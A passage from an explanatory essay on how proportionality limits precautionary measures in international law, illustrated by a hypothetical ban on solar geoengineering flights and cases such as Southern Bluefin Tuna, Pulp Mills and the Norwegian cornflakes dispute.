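# Proportionality limits on precautionary measures in international law

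## Precaution and proportionality in international law

The precautionary principle, also called the precautionary approach, is a rule of international law and policy that a state may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone measures against a serious threat. Proportionality limits the measures the state may take. A proportionate measure helps to achieve its aim, restricts people no more than the aim requires, and does not burden them excessively for what it achieves. Precaution developed in environmental law and proportionality in domestic administrative law, but a court may have to apply both to the same facts.

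The hard cases are bans on things that may be very dangerous but have not yet harmed anyone. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, could produce such a case. *The ICJ's Caution Regarding Precaution* (Shrivastava, 2025) lists dangers that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change sees in geoengineering, including disrupted weather and threats to food security. Suppose a company has built aircraft for solar geoengineering and a state permanently bans all such flights. The company demands compensation, or its home state complains that the ban breaks a treaty between the two countries. A tribunal must then decide whether the ban was justified, even though there is no known victim and the state could have licensed small trials instead. A government that banned an AI capability no system has yet demonstrated would face the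 same objections.

### Principle 15

Both sides would start from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, states are to apply the precautionary approach widely, "according to their capabilities". Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", they are not to use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to prevent environmental degradation.

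Four phrases narrow the principle. "Serious or irreversible damage" sets how bad the feared outcome must be, and "full scientific certainty" leaves open how much evidence short of certainty is enough. "Cost-effective measures" describes the kind of response a state may not postpone. "According to their capabilities" lets a poor state do less than a rich one. The wording neither mentions bans nor rules them out. Lawyers disagree over whether it obliges a state to act or only allows it to.

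The word "proportionate" does not appear in Principle 15. An objector can still cite Principle 12 of the declaration, under which environmental trade measures should not amount to arbitrary discrimination or a "disguised restriction on international trade". Under the same principle, states should avoid acting alone against environmental problems outside their own jurisdiction.

Lawyers often trace the precautionary principle to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of foresight in West German environmental law of the 1970s. *The Precautionary Principle*, a brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, instead starts with Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969. The Act reversed the burden of proof for hazardous activities, so that the authorities could restrict or ban an activity based on the mere risk of harm. The World Charter for Nature, a United Nations resolution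 of 1982, called for "special precautions" against discharges of radioactive or toxic waste. Ministers from the North Sea countries also included precaution in their declarations during the 1980s. The Rio Declaration then supplied the wording that many later texts borrow.

### Declaration, treaty and custom

The weight that a tribunal can give to Principle 15 depends on its legal status. A declaration is a statement of policy and binds nobody by itself. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary international law binds states generally, whether or not they have signed a treaty. It exists when states follow a consistent practice and believe that the law requires it (*opinio juris*).

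Principle 15 began in a declaration and spread into treaties. In *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, Nicolas de Sadeleer counted some 60 multilateral treaties that contain precaution, and more than a dozen definitions of it across treaties and declarations. The legal force of a precaution provision depends on its verb and its place in the treaty. Parties to the 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic "shall apply" the principle, while parties to the 1998 convention on the Rhine "shall be guided by" it. The Convention on Biological Diversity includes precaution in its preamble, which helps a court interpret the treaty but creates no duty.

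A declaration can also become binding when binding rules refer to it. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois (2019), in *The Role of International Law in the Promotion of the Precautionary Principle*, give the example of deep-sea mining. The regulations for the international seabed require states to apply precaution "as reflected in Principle 15" of the Rio Declaration when they sponsor mining companies. Principle 15 was not binding when it was adopted in 1992, but the regulations make it an obligation for these states.

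If the two countries in the geoengineering dispute share no treaty of this kind, the state that imposed the ban would want precaution to count as customary international law. In *From Abundance to Indeterminacy*, Pedersen (2014) divides the lawyers who write on this into a "custom camp" and a "no-custom camp", and thinks that both misunderstand the principle and the nature of custom. The first camp can cite the number of treaties. De Sadeleer leans that way and suggests that precaution may have become custom "at least at the regional level". The second camp can reply that a dozen definitions are poor evidence of one consistent practice, and that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, has never declared precaution to be custom.

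The ICJ has had several chances to rule on precaution. In the 1990s Hungary defended, partly on precautionary grounds, its decision to stop work on a Danube dam that it had agreed by treaty to build. The ICJ accepted that the environmental concerns were serious but rejected the defence, because dangers so uncertain did not amount to the "grave and imminent peril" that excuses a state from a treaty. It did not rule on precaution, though its 1997 judgment noted that both parties agreed on the need for precautionary measures. When the European Court of Human Rights quoted this remark in *Tătar v. Romania* in 2009, it left out the words about the parties' agreement. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois point out that this omission made a point the two litigants had conceded appear to be one the ICJ itself had recognised.

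The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea provided a firmer argument in 2011. It saw only a "trend" towards making precaution customary law, but it also called precaution an "integral part" of due diligence. Due diligence, the duty to make the efforts that a risk calls for without guaranteeing the result, is already customary law. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois infer that precaution, as part of due diligence, also has its source in custom.

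In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice adopted the chamber's premise but stopped short of that conclusion. It agreed that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and said that precaution "guides States" in determining what their customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm requires. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, counts two customary duties in the opinion, prevention and co-operation. Precaution appears separately, among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules. It still ranks above the polluter-pays principle, which the court left out of the applicable law.

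Commentators read the opinion differently, but their readings are compatible. Shrivastava concludes that the court did not affirm precaution as a self-contained principle, and reports that Judges Yusuf and Charlesworth criticised it for writing "approach or principle" without choosing. The United States has preferred "approach" and the European Union "principle", though De Sadeleer considers the dispute semantic and treats the terms as equivalent. Foster writes in *Science and the Precautionary Principle* that the court embraced precaution "with thoroughness and care" and let it inform both treaty law and custom. Foster is describing how much the court used precaution, while Shrivastava is describing its legal status, on which the text of the opinion supports him.

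A state defending a ban can therefore use precaution to interpret a duty or treaty right it already has. Precaution alone is a weak answer to the charge that the ban breaks a treaty, as Hungary found. Even the 2025 opinion, though authoritative, is not binding. *The UK's explanation of vote on the UN General Assembly resolution* repeats the orthodox view that neither the Assembly's resolutions nor the ICJ's advisory opinions bind states.

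### The three steps of proportionality review

Even if the state had some right to act, the tribunal still has to decide whether it went too far. Courts that review proportionality in full do so in three steps. For example, they could apply these steps to a town that finds toxic algae in its bathing lake and bans swimming for the whole summer.

The first step is suitability, meaning that the measure must contribute to its aim. The swimming ban does, because people who stay out of the water do not swallow the toxin. If the algae were making people ill through the drinking water instead, the ban would not be suitable.

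The next step is necessity, which a measure fails if a less restrictive one would achieve the aim equally well. The swimmers propose testing the water weekly and opening the lake whenever the result is clean. If the algae can bloom within two days, people will sometimes swim in bad water despite the weekly test. Whether that matters depends on how much risk the town has decided to accept, which lawyers call its level of protection. A town that accepts no poisoning at all can reject the weekly test, but one that tolerates the occasional rash will struggle to justify rejecting it. The same holds for states, which gives them a reason to set a high level of protection.

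The third step, balancing, compares the burden of the measure with what it achieves. If the lake is the only place where the town's children can learn to swim, and the algae cause nothing worse than a rash, the ban may be excessive even though no milder measure would protect people as well. The burden can include new dangers as well as lost money or freedom. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan closed most of its nuclear plants. IISD thinks the closures probably prevented serious damage, but notes critics' complaint that Japan had to import fossil fuels to replace the nuclear power, which raised energy prices and greenhouse gas emissions.

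A state that acts on precaution often does not know how likely the harm is, or whether it will happen at all, which makes every step of the proportionality test harder to apply. At the first step, the state cannot prove that a ban on geoengineering flights prevents a drought if nobody knows whether the flights would cause one. At the second, a company challenging the ban cannot prove that small licensed trials would be just as safe. At the third, the tribunal has to weigh a known loss against a harm of unknown size. Much then depends on which side has to prove its case and how far the tribunal defers to the government's judgment.

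### Why the forum matters

International law has no single proportionality test. Some treaties require a measure to be "necessary", others forbid arbitrary or discriminatory measures, and some tribunals never reach the balancing step. The same word can also mean different things in different treaties. India and Pakistan went to arbitration over a hydroelectric project under their Indus Waters Treaty of 1960. Pedersen records that the arbitrators gave the word "necessary" its normal meaning and found the concepts of necessity from trade and investment law "inapposite".

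Some versions of the precautionary principle include a proportionality limit. In *Tătar*, the European Court of Human Rights based its account of the principle on the Rio Declaration but replaced Rio's "cost-effective measures" with "effective and proportionate measures". The philosopher David Resnik's version, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, similarly calls for "reasonable measures" against plausible and serious threats. His signs of a reasonable measure include that it works, is proportional to the threat and is cost-effective. Resnik presents these as rough criteria, and none of them determines what a judge should do when a ban is effective but very expensive.

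The result of a challenge to the ban can depend on which forum hears it, because each applies its own legal text and its own standard of review, meaning how closely it examines a government's decision. The geoengineering company might bring an investment claim if a treaty protects its investment. Its home state might bring a trade complaint if the ban keeps out imported equipment. Inside the European Union, the company could challenge the ban in the Union's own courts.

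### The range of possible measures

The necessity step makes sense only if there are alternatives to compare. De Sadeleer leaves open whether precaution calls for moratoria or only control and surveillance, and how long such measures should last. The table lists the main options roughly from lightest to heaviest. Every option before the last is a lesser measure, meaning one short of outright prohibition.

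| Measure | Effect on the activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | None; the state studies the danger | The ICJ's 2025 opinion treats the pursuit of scientific information as part of due diligence |
| Notification and reporting | Continues, but those responsible share information | In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information on the risks of a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield |
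| Assessment and testing | Waits until someone has studied its effects | Environmental impact assessment of industrial projects that may harm a neighbouring state |
| Licensing | Goes ahead under conditions and supervision | Seabed mining, where the sponsoring state must oblige its companies to take precautions |
| Limited ban | Stops for one use, place or product | The 2001 treaty against harmful organotin compounds in ships' paint |
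| Moratorium | Stops until a set date or until set conditions are met | Peru's moratorium on genetically modified crops |
| Outright prohibition | Stops, with no permit, exception or end date | The ban on all geoengineering flights in the example above |

The order is only approximate. A ten-year moratorium on everything a company does can hurt it more than a permanent ban on one of its products, and a moratorium that the government renews without looking at the evidence is hard to tell from a prohibition. A duty to review can make a measure less restrictive. Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety of 2000, a state may refuse to import a living modified organism as a precaution. The refusal may have no end date, but the state must review it in the light of new scientific evidence if the exporting country asks, which gives the exporter a way to get it lifted.

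## Whether precaution permits action or requires it

The Cartagena Protocol allows an importing state to refuse a modified organism as a precaution but does not require it to. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is less clear about whether precaution is optional. A state that bans geoengineering flights could cite it before a tribunal to argue that international law required the ban, while a state that allows the flights could cite it to tell worried neighbours that it had no duty to take precautions.

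### The grammar of Principle 15

The first sentence of Principle 15 is an instruction, since it uses the word "shall". The second only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Neither requires a particular measure or sets a deadline for one.

The American lawyer Daniel Bodansky has pointed out that if this wording forbids only uncertainty as an excuse, a government can still delay for other reasons, such as the cost of acting or the jobs at stake. Trouwborst (2006), in *Third Leg of the Tripod*, admits that the text can be read this way but argues that it still contains a duty, because a rule against postponing something makes sense only if one ought to do it in the first place. Trouwborst also argues that the rule must cover a state that never acts, since that state has postponed its measures indefinitely. Some later texts cover inaction explicitly. In a 2001 convention on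 fisheries in the South-East Atlantic, the parties agreed not to use poor information as a reason for "postponing or failing to take" conservation measures.

Trouwborst and Bodansky both have a point. Suppose an employer announces that bad weather is no excuse for missing work. The announcement presupposes that employees have to come to work, as Trouwborst would say, but an employee with a fever can still stay at home, as Bodansky would say. Principle 15 likewise presupposes that states should respond to serious threats, and it takes away one excuse for not doing so, namely scientific uncertainty.

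The text of Principle 15 partly allows the other excuses. Freestone (2011), in *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, calls the wording "equivocal" because states need only take "cost-effective" measures "according to their capabilities". The United States reportedly introduced these phrases at the Rio conference. Principle 15 therefore does not rule out the argument of a government that accepts the danger but finds every available measure too expensive.

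### A right at one level, a duty at the next

Trouwborst searched treaties, declarations, national laws and court pleadings for a common rule and found one. Under that rule, a state has a right to act when there are reasonable grounds for concern that an activity may cause significant environmental harm, and a duty to act when the harm may be serious or irreversible. In both cases, the action must be "effective and proportional".

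If studies suggest that geoengineering flights could reduce rainfall in one valley for a season, and that harm is significant but not serious, the state may restrict the flights but is not required to. If the studies suggest that the flights could disrupt the monsoon for decades, the state must take some measure to address them.

A right to take precautionary action matters when a measure conflicts with another state's right, such as freedom of navigation or a treaty promise to admit its goods. Trouwborst largely accepts that it adds nothing where no other state's rights are involved, because a state can already regulate companies on its own territory. The home state of the geoengineering company relies on a treaty promise of this kind. A precautionary right would give the banning state a legal right to invoke in response, although Hungary's defeat over the Danube dam suggests that the promise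 might still prevail.

The main evidence for the duty is that states almost always write precaution into their legal texts with "shall", "must" or "should". Only one provision in the legal instruments Trouwborst reviewed was merely permissive, a clause in the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. Governments have also accepted the duty in litigation. When Malaysia took Singapore to court over land reclamation in 2003, lawyers for both countries agreed that precaution may require a state to act before any harm is apparent.

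This evidence shows that a duty exists more clearly than it shows what the duty requires. A state that "shall apply the precautionary approach" has an obligation, but it can argue that commissioning a study met it. The evidence also does not settle whether precaution is customary international law, because many of the texts are only declarations.

### Stewart's four versions of precaution

Trouwborst's rule determines whether a state must act, but not what it must do. The American administrative lawyer Stewart was more concerned with the content of the response. *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (Stewart, 2002) distinguishes four versions of the precautionary principle, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

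| Version | Rule for an activity with uncertain but possibly significant harm | Effect on geoengineering flights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty does not automatically bar regulation | The state may regulate the flights but does not have to |
| Margin of safety | Regulators keep the activity well below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm | The company may release only a fraction of the amount that models show to be harmless |
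| Best available technology | The operator uses the best available technology to reduce the risk, unless it shows that there is no appreciable risk | The company may fly, but with the safest particles and equipment on the market |
| Prohibition | The activity stays banned until the operator shows that there is no appreciable risk | The company may not fly until it proves the flights safe |

Principle 15 is slightly stronger than the non-preclusion version, which lets a regulator act despite uncertainty. Principle 15 also forbids the regulator from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Trouwborst's duty goes further and requires a response. A safety margin, a technology rule or a ban could satisfy the duty if effective and proportional.

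Stewart rejects the technology and prohibition versions, in which uncertainty about a possibly significant harm is enough to trigger strict controls. Suppose one chemical is known to kill ten people a year, while another, equally deadly on average, has an even chance of killing twenty or none. If a regulator bans the second only because its effects are uncertain but allows the first under ordinary rules, that distinction does not make anyone safer. Stewart concludes that these strong versions would leave society worse off.

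Stewart still thinks regulators should consider how strongly people want to avoid very large harms, and what they could learn before allowing a risky activity to start. Both can justify a lot of caution. If geoengineering could do permanent damage and a two-year study would show whether it does, a two-year delay may be well justified. Stewart's objection is therefore stronger against a permanent ban than against a moratorium until the results are in.

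### Tuna, pulp mills and the seabed

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) had to decide in 1999 whether to impose measures while the science was in dispute. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had agreed on national quotas for southern bluefin tuna. In 1998 Japan started an experimental fishing programme that caught tuna beyond its quota. Japan said it needed the programme to estimate whether the stock could recover. Australia and New Zealand replied that the extra catch could endanger the stock, and asked ITLOS for urgent measures until an arbitral tribunal could hear the case.

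In ITLOS's *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), the judges ordered measures even though they acknowledged that they could not "conclusively assess" the scientific evidence. They said that the three countries should act with "prudence and caution". By 18 votes to 4, they told the countries to keep their annual catches to the last agreed quotas of 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. They also barred any experimental catch unless the other countries agreed to it or it counted against the quota.

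The ITLOS order was binding, and the judges made it despite the uncertainty, so it supports the view that precaution can require action. It is weaker evidence about dangers that nobody has yet observed, because all three countries accepted that the stock was at its lowest level in history. They disagreed about whether it was improving and what would help. The judges did not name the precautionary principle in their reasoning. They relied on their existing power under the Convention on the Law of the Sea to protect the parties' rights and prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Commercial fishing continued, and neither Australia nor New Zealand had asked ITLOS to stop it. In 2000 the arbitral tribunal decided that it had no jurisdiction and revoked the order.

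In a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ had to decide whether one side must prove that an activity is dangerous or the other must prove that it is safe. In 2005 Uruguay had authorised a pulp mill, one of the largest in the world, on the river that forms the border between the two countries. The mill had been running since November 2007 (Payne 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). Argentina argued that the countries' 1975 treaty on the river took a precautionary approach, which reversed the burden of proof and required Uruguay to show that the mill was safe.

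In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the ICJ accepted that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting the treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof. Each country had to prove the facts it asserted, though the court expected Uruguay to provide evidence that only it held.

This ruling concerns who has the burden of proof, and leaves room for precaution to affect how much they have to prove. Under Trouwborst's rule, a complaining state would need to prove only that there are reasonable grounds for concern that a mill will poison a river. But the ruling makes it hard to treat Stewart's prohibition version as general international law, because that version requires the operator to prove safety. States can still adopt such a rule in a treaty or their own legislation.

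The ICJ found that Uruguay had breached its duties to co-operate with Argentina and with the joint river commission while planning the mills. It found no breach of Uruguay's duties to protect the environment, so the mill could keep running. The court also held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, and it linked this requirement to due diligence. The case therefore established a duty to assess a dangerous project beforehand, but not a duty to stop it. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* regrets that the majority said so little about precaution, since both countries had invoked the principles of environmental law. The judge wrote that the majority's reasons for not dwelling on those principles "escape my comprehension".

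The Seabed Disputes Chamber said more on the question a year later. Nauru, a Pacific island state of fewer than 10,000 people, had sponsored a company that wanted to explore the international seabed for minerals. Nauru feared that it could owe more than it could pay if the company caused damage. At its prompting, the international body that governs seabed mining asked the chamber what a sponsoring state must do.

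In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011), the chamber said that a sponsoring state owes due diligence, meaning it must "exercise best possible efforts" to make the company it sponsors follow the rules. Lawyers call this a duty of conduct, not a duty of result. If the company causes damage by breaking the rules, the state is not liable so long as it had adopted reasonably appropriate laws and administrative measures.

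The required effort depends on the risk. Prospecting for minerals is generally less risky than exploration, and exploration less risky than extraction, so the state must be strictest about extraction. The standard can also rise, because new knowledge may show that once-adequate measures are no longer enough. Because the chamber counted precaution as part of this duty, a sponsoring state must respond to plausible signs of risk even where the seabed regulations, which expressly mention precaution, do not apply.

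Freestone welcomed the opinion for endorsing a legal obligation to take precautions and for holding developing countries to the same environmental obligations as rich ones. Otherwise mining companies could look for a lenient sponsor. However, the chamber accepted that precaution may require more of states with greater capabilities, because Principle 15 contains that qualification. The advice concerned an industry that the Convention on the Law of the Sea permits and regulates, so the chamber did not need to consider whether precaution could ever require a state to refuse to sponsor any mining.

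Courts have since raised the standard of effort they expect from states on climate change. In 2024 ITLOS advised that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from greenhouse gases. It called this a duty of "stringent" due diligence because of the high risk of serious and irreversible harm. Cheigh (2024), in *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, objects that ITLOS did not explain what "stringent" means, even though claims against states may depend on its meaning. The ICJ also called for stringent due diligence in its 2025 opinion, but neither court told states to ban fossil fuels.

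### From a duty to act to a duty to ban

Even if the state in the geoengineering dispute convinces the tribunal that it had a duty to act, it must still justify its ban, because other measures might have fulfilled that duty. The law required it to ban the flights only if no milder measure would have been effective and the ban was not excessive. If licensed trials would have given enough protection, the state was not obliged to impose the ban, and the company can challenge it as disproportionate.

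Trouwborst thinks that measures should be more rigorous when the risk is greater, meaning that the harm would be worse or is more likely. The European Commission has said that a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and "the sole possible response" in others. Trouwborst thinks that a ban is clearly the only proportionate response in a "relatively extreme situation", where the harm is probable, very serious and irreversible.

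The World Charter for Nature, a 1982 United Nations resolution, follows the same pattern. States are to avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. An activity likely to pose a significant risk needs an exhaustive examination first, and should not proceed if its possible effects are "not fully understood". An activity that merely may disturb nature needs only an assessment of its consequences and careful planning. The second rule comes close to Stewart's prohibition version, since the activity's proponents must also show that its benefits outweigh the possible damage. But the Charter is not binding, and the ICJ declined to read a similar burden into the 1975 river treaty.

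A duty to act can also arise from a very unlikely disaster, and research may be enough to fulfil it. Trouwborst gives the example of an asteroid striking the Earth. In 1990 the United States Congress authorised two costly NASA studies, reasoning that a collision was extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences. Trouwborst argues that this risk is large enough to oblige states to take precautions, and counts the studies among them. The example is less helpful for deciding about bans, because the danger does not come from an activity that a state could prohibit. With geoengineering, a state can study the danger and stop the flights in the meantime.

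Two of Trouwborst's further conditions favour different measures. If it is doubtful whether a measure would work, the state should err on the side of protecting the environment. This favours a ban, since a government can nearly always find some doubt about whether a licence condition will hold. But Trouwborst, in *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law*, also requires states to review their measures regularly and keep them no longer than necessary, and an outright prohibition that nobody ever reviews fails this condition. A moratorium can meet both conditions. Trouwborst calls it "the most obviously precautionary measure", and lists research, impact assessments and safety margins as other typical measures.

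Due diligence leads to a similar result whether or not precaution is customary law. It is a duty of conduct, so a state can normally choose its own means, such as laws, inspections and licences. As the danger grows, fewer of these means are adequate. A state would have to ban an activity once a diligent state could no longer rely on anything less. No court in the cases above found that a state had reached this point. The courts ordered catch limits, required an impact assessment and called for adequate laws, and the activities continued.

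### Whether customary law can rule out a technology in advance

Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, considers whether customary law might already forbid some technologies before anyone has used them. The relevant rule is each state's duty to prevent significant environmental harm to other states and to areas beyond national borders. Courts have repeatedly enforced this duty after harm occurred. No international court has yet found a breach without material harm, though Sulyok thinks such a breach is possible.

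Solar geoengineering is a good test of whether precaution permits action or requires it, because nobody has deployed it and its side effects would almost certainly cross borders. Aircraft might have to spray aerosols for centuries, which could damage the ozone layer. If the spraying suddenly stopped, temperatures would jump, an effect scientists call termination shock. Some scholars argue that this risk is already foreseeable enough to oblige states not to start.

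Sulyok sets out three ways to read the duty of prevention:

- **A ban in advance.** States may not deploy the technology, at least for as long as they cannot exclude harm across borders with certainty.
- **Permission with safeguards.** States may develop and deploy it if they meet legal conditions, such as impact assessments and transparency.
- **Regulation of side effects.** States may go ahead if they take some steps to reduce the harm and deal with whatever harm follows.

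Sulyok finds the side-effects reading the hardest to defend because the duty is supposed to prevent harm, and under this reading the law mostly applies only after harm has occurred. Sulyok also cites the ICJ's judgment on genocide in Bosnia, in which the court reasoned that a state cannot have fulfilled a duty to prevent something in which it actively took part. By analogy, a state that sprays aerosols knowing that they will harm its neighbours cannot claim it tried to prevent the harm. The analogy is persuasive when the state knows that harm will follow, but weaker when the state has only some reason to fear it, as is usual when precaution is at issue.

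Sulyok supports a ban in advance by citing existing prohibitions on chemical and biological weapons and on substances that destroy the ozone layer, as well as the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI because they pose unacceptable risks. These examples show that lawmakers are willing to ban technologies, but they are weak evidence about custom because states agreed to the weapons and ozone bans by treaty, and the European Union enacted its AI rules as legislation. Whether custom also obliges states to regulate AI is a separate dispute.

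The stronger argument for this reading comes from the 2024 climate opinion, in which ITLOS advised that states must take all measures necessary to ensure that greenhouse gas emissions under their control do not damage other states. Sulyok thinks it takes "only one logical step" to conclude that states must eventually phase out fossil fuels, since the emissions inevitably harm the sea. ITLOS did not take that step. Sulyok acknowledges that the argument is harder to make for geoengineering, because fossil fuels have already done widespread damage while the case against geoengineering rests entirely on future harm.

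The safeguards reading fits the case law best. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the ICJ did not find nuclear weapons unlawful on environmental grounds, but it said states must take environmental factors into account. In 2021 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted non-binding guidelines on protecting the atmosphere. They call for "prudence and caution", full disclosure and impact assessments in large-scale geoengineering, but do not ban it. Sulyok replies that such safeguards are vague and slow to negotiate, and that this reading assumes geoengineering can be done without harming other countries. Some scientific projections contradict that assumption.

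The choice between a ban and safeguards therefore depends heavily on whether any deployment is certain to do significant harm across borders. If it is, no safeguard can prevent the harm, and a state that takes prevention seriously has to forgo deployment. If the harm is only possible, a ban in advance would require states to prove the technology safe before using it. That would amount to Stewart's prohibition version, and the ICJ's reluctance to reverse the burden of proof counts against it. Even a ban on deployment might not cover a small trial, because it is unsettled whether research requires the same degree of care.

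If customary law did forbid deploying geoengineering, states that wanted it could not easily escape the ban by signing a treaty among themselves, because a treaty cannot oblige other states to accept serious environmental harm without their consent. Supporters could instead try to change the customary rule, but the new practice would have to include the states whose interests are specially affected. Sulyok argues that these include the countries that would suffer the changed weather as well as those that own the aircraft. Affected countries seem unlikely to agree. When Switzerland proposed further research on solar geoengineering at the United Nations Environment Assembly in February 2024, African states refused even to discuss it.

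## How serious the damage must be and how much evidence is needed

The severity of the feared harm and the amount of evidence for it determine whether a state may restrict geoengineering flights, must restrict them, or has no precautionary case for doing so. In *Third Leg of the Tripod*, Trouwborst plots both factors on one diagram, where any threat can be placed by its likelihood, from zero to near certainty, on the horizontal axis and its gravity on the vertical axis.

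The diagram shows two minimum conditions for precaution. The possible harm must be significant (the lower horizontal line), and there must be "reasonable grounds for concern" (the vertical line). Precaution therefore does not apply to lesser harm, even if it is certain, or to harm without such grounds, however severe it would be. When both conditions are met, there is a right to act, which becomes a duty if the harm would be serious or irreversible (the higher horizontal line).

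Beyond these lines, measures may become stricter as the combined risk rises. Harm that is fairly mild and unlikely supports only light measures. Harm that is either grave or likely supports rigorous measures, and harm that is both supports very rigorous ones. If new research made a failed monsoon look twice as likely, a state could tighten its rules on the flights even though the feared harm was no worse. But the diagram only ranks responses without defining how strict each one is, so a judge could not use it to decide whether a particular risk calls for a licence or a ban.

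The two axes match the reasons states adopted precaution. Trouwborst traces their decision to scientific findings that environmental damage is often worse and harder to undo than people had thought, and that its severity and probability are hard to predict.

### Significant, serious and irreversible harm

Decision-makers must determine whether an effect is harmful on balance before they can assess how serious the harm is. Wind turbines kill birds and spoil landscapes, but they also reduce the use of fossil fuels. Geoengineering raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since it could cool one region while drying out another.

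Harm is significant if it is tangible, appreciable and measurable, rather than minor or trivial. Trouwborst considers this a low threshold. These terms describe the harm that could occur, so a state need not wait until it has measured any. Small effects can also add up, and European Union nature law takes account of the combined effect of several activities. On that approach, a tenth company's flights might cross the threshold even though the first company's did not.

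Serious harm lies higher on the same scale. Its main signs are how long the damage lasts and how far it spreads, but how much is left to damage also matters. In the dispute over Singapore's land reclamation, Malaysia's counsel argued that the work already done made any further loss more serious, because less of the natural area remained. Trouwborst thinks a collapse of lion populations across Africa would plainly be serious. A fall of a quarter in the lion population of a single national park would be a hard case, and the government's own values would matter most in deciding it.

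A government's earlier statements may limit its freedom to call damage minor. In the bluefin tuna dispute, all three countries agreed that the stock was "severely depleted", so none of them could easily have dismissed further losses. States that joined the 1971 convention on wetlands accepted that losing them would be "irreparable". Trouwborst would also presume that harm is serious if it breaches an agreed environmental standard, unless the government shows otherwise.

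Some harm, such as extinction, is irreversible in fact, and some is irreversible only in practice. A severely depleted fish stock or land that has turned to desert might recover one day, but Trouwborst counts the damage as irreversible in practice if nature would probably need several human generations to repair it. Without some limit of this kind, the term would be useless because it could cover every event or, if recovery could take any amount of time, almost none.

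Principle 15 covers "serious or irreversible" damage, so harm needs to meet only one of the two conditions. Suppose the flights could wipe out an alpine flower that grows on only one mountain. The loss might be too small to count as serious, but it would be irreversible. If the flights could instead halve the monsoon rains for five years, after which the rains would return, the harm would be serious but reversible. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, misquote the phrase as "serious and irreversible", which would exclude both cases.

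Some versions of the precautionary principle set no minimum for how serious the threatened harm must be. One is the statement that about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it applies whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". Taken literally, it would call for precautions even against minor harm, such as a haze that lasted one afternoon.

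### How much evidence is enough

Lawyers describe the evidence needed for precaution in several ways. Trouwborst and the European Commission use the phrase "reasonable grounds for concern". The Seabed Disputes Chamber in 2011, and later the ICJ, referred to "plausible indications of potential risks". Courts that apply Europe's free-trade rules say that a "purely hypothetical" risk is not enough, meaning a risk supported only by the fact that nobody can rule it out.

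None of these phrases requires proof that harm is probable, and none contains a percentage. Trouwborst argues that the threshold cannot depend on a calculable probability, because precaution would then add almost nothing to states' existing duty to prevent risks they can calculate. If climate models put the chance of a drought anywhere between 1 and 40 per cent, a state would not have to determine the exact figure before acting.

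The phrases differ more in their consequences than in their meaning. Plausible indications trigger a duty of due diligence, which a state may be able to meet with a study. The European courts use their phrase to judge governments that have already banned something, and they expect those governments to have assessed the risk thoroughly.

The novelty of an activity is also not enough to justify precautionary measures. Trouwborst finds no legal text that limits precaution to new technologies, and cites research suggesting that governments tend to treat established industries more leniently. The same thresholds for damage and evidence apply to an old fishery and to the first geoengineering flight.

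### Norway's cornflakes and Denmark's vitamins

European judges addressed what counts as a purely hypothetical risk in two disputes over breakfast cereal and other fortified foods. In 1997 Kellogg's asked to sell cornflakes with added iron and three B vitamins in Norway. The food authority refused, mainly because Norwegians did not need the extra nutrients. When Kellogg's appealed, the health ministry argued that approving the cornflakes would require it to approve every similar product, and that people might then consume too much of some nutrients. It did not claim that the cornflakes themselves were dangerous.

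The case, *EFTA Surveillance Authority v Norway* (2001), went to the EFTA Court, which applies the European single market's rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The judges called the ministry's prediction "too hypothetical and conjectural". Norway could assess each later application on its merits and take account of everything already on sale. The judges said that a government may consider additional sources of a nutrient that it can reasonably foresee, but the ministry had wrongly assumed that it would have no power to stop them.

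Norway later produced better evidence. Some 20,000 Norwegians had inherited a tendency to iron overload from both parents, and at least 500,000 had inherited it from one. Healthy men and older women were also at risk of storing too much iron. But Norway admitted that it could not prove that the cornflakes alone were harmful. Its policy was also inconsistent, because it allowed brown whey cheese with up to 10 milligrams of added iron per 100 grams, while the cornflakes contained 7.

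Norway lost because the court had to judge its conduct as of January 2000, and Norway did not assess the risk comprehensively until the court proceedings. By the time of the judgment there were also signs that Norway would withdraw permission for the iron in the cheese, and the court said that nobody had shown a material breach at that later date. Refusing the same cornflakes was therefore unlawful in 2000 but may have been lawful in 2001.

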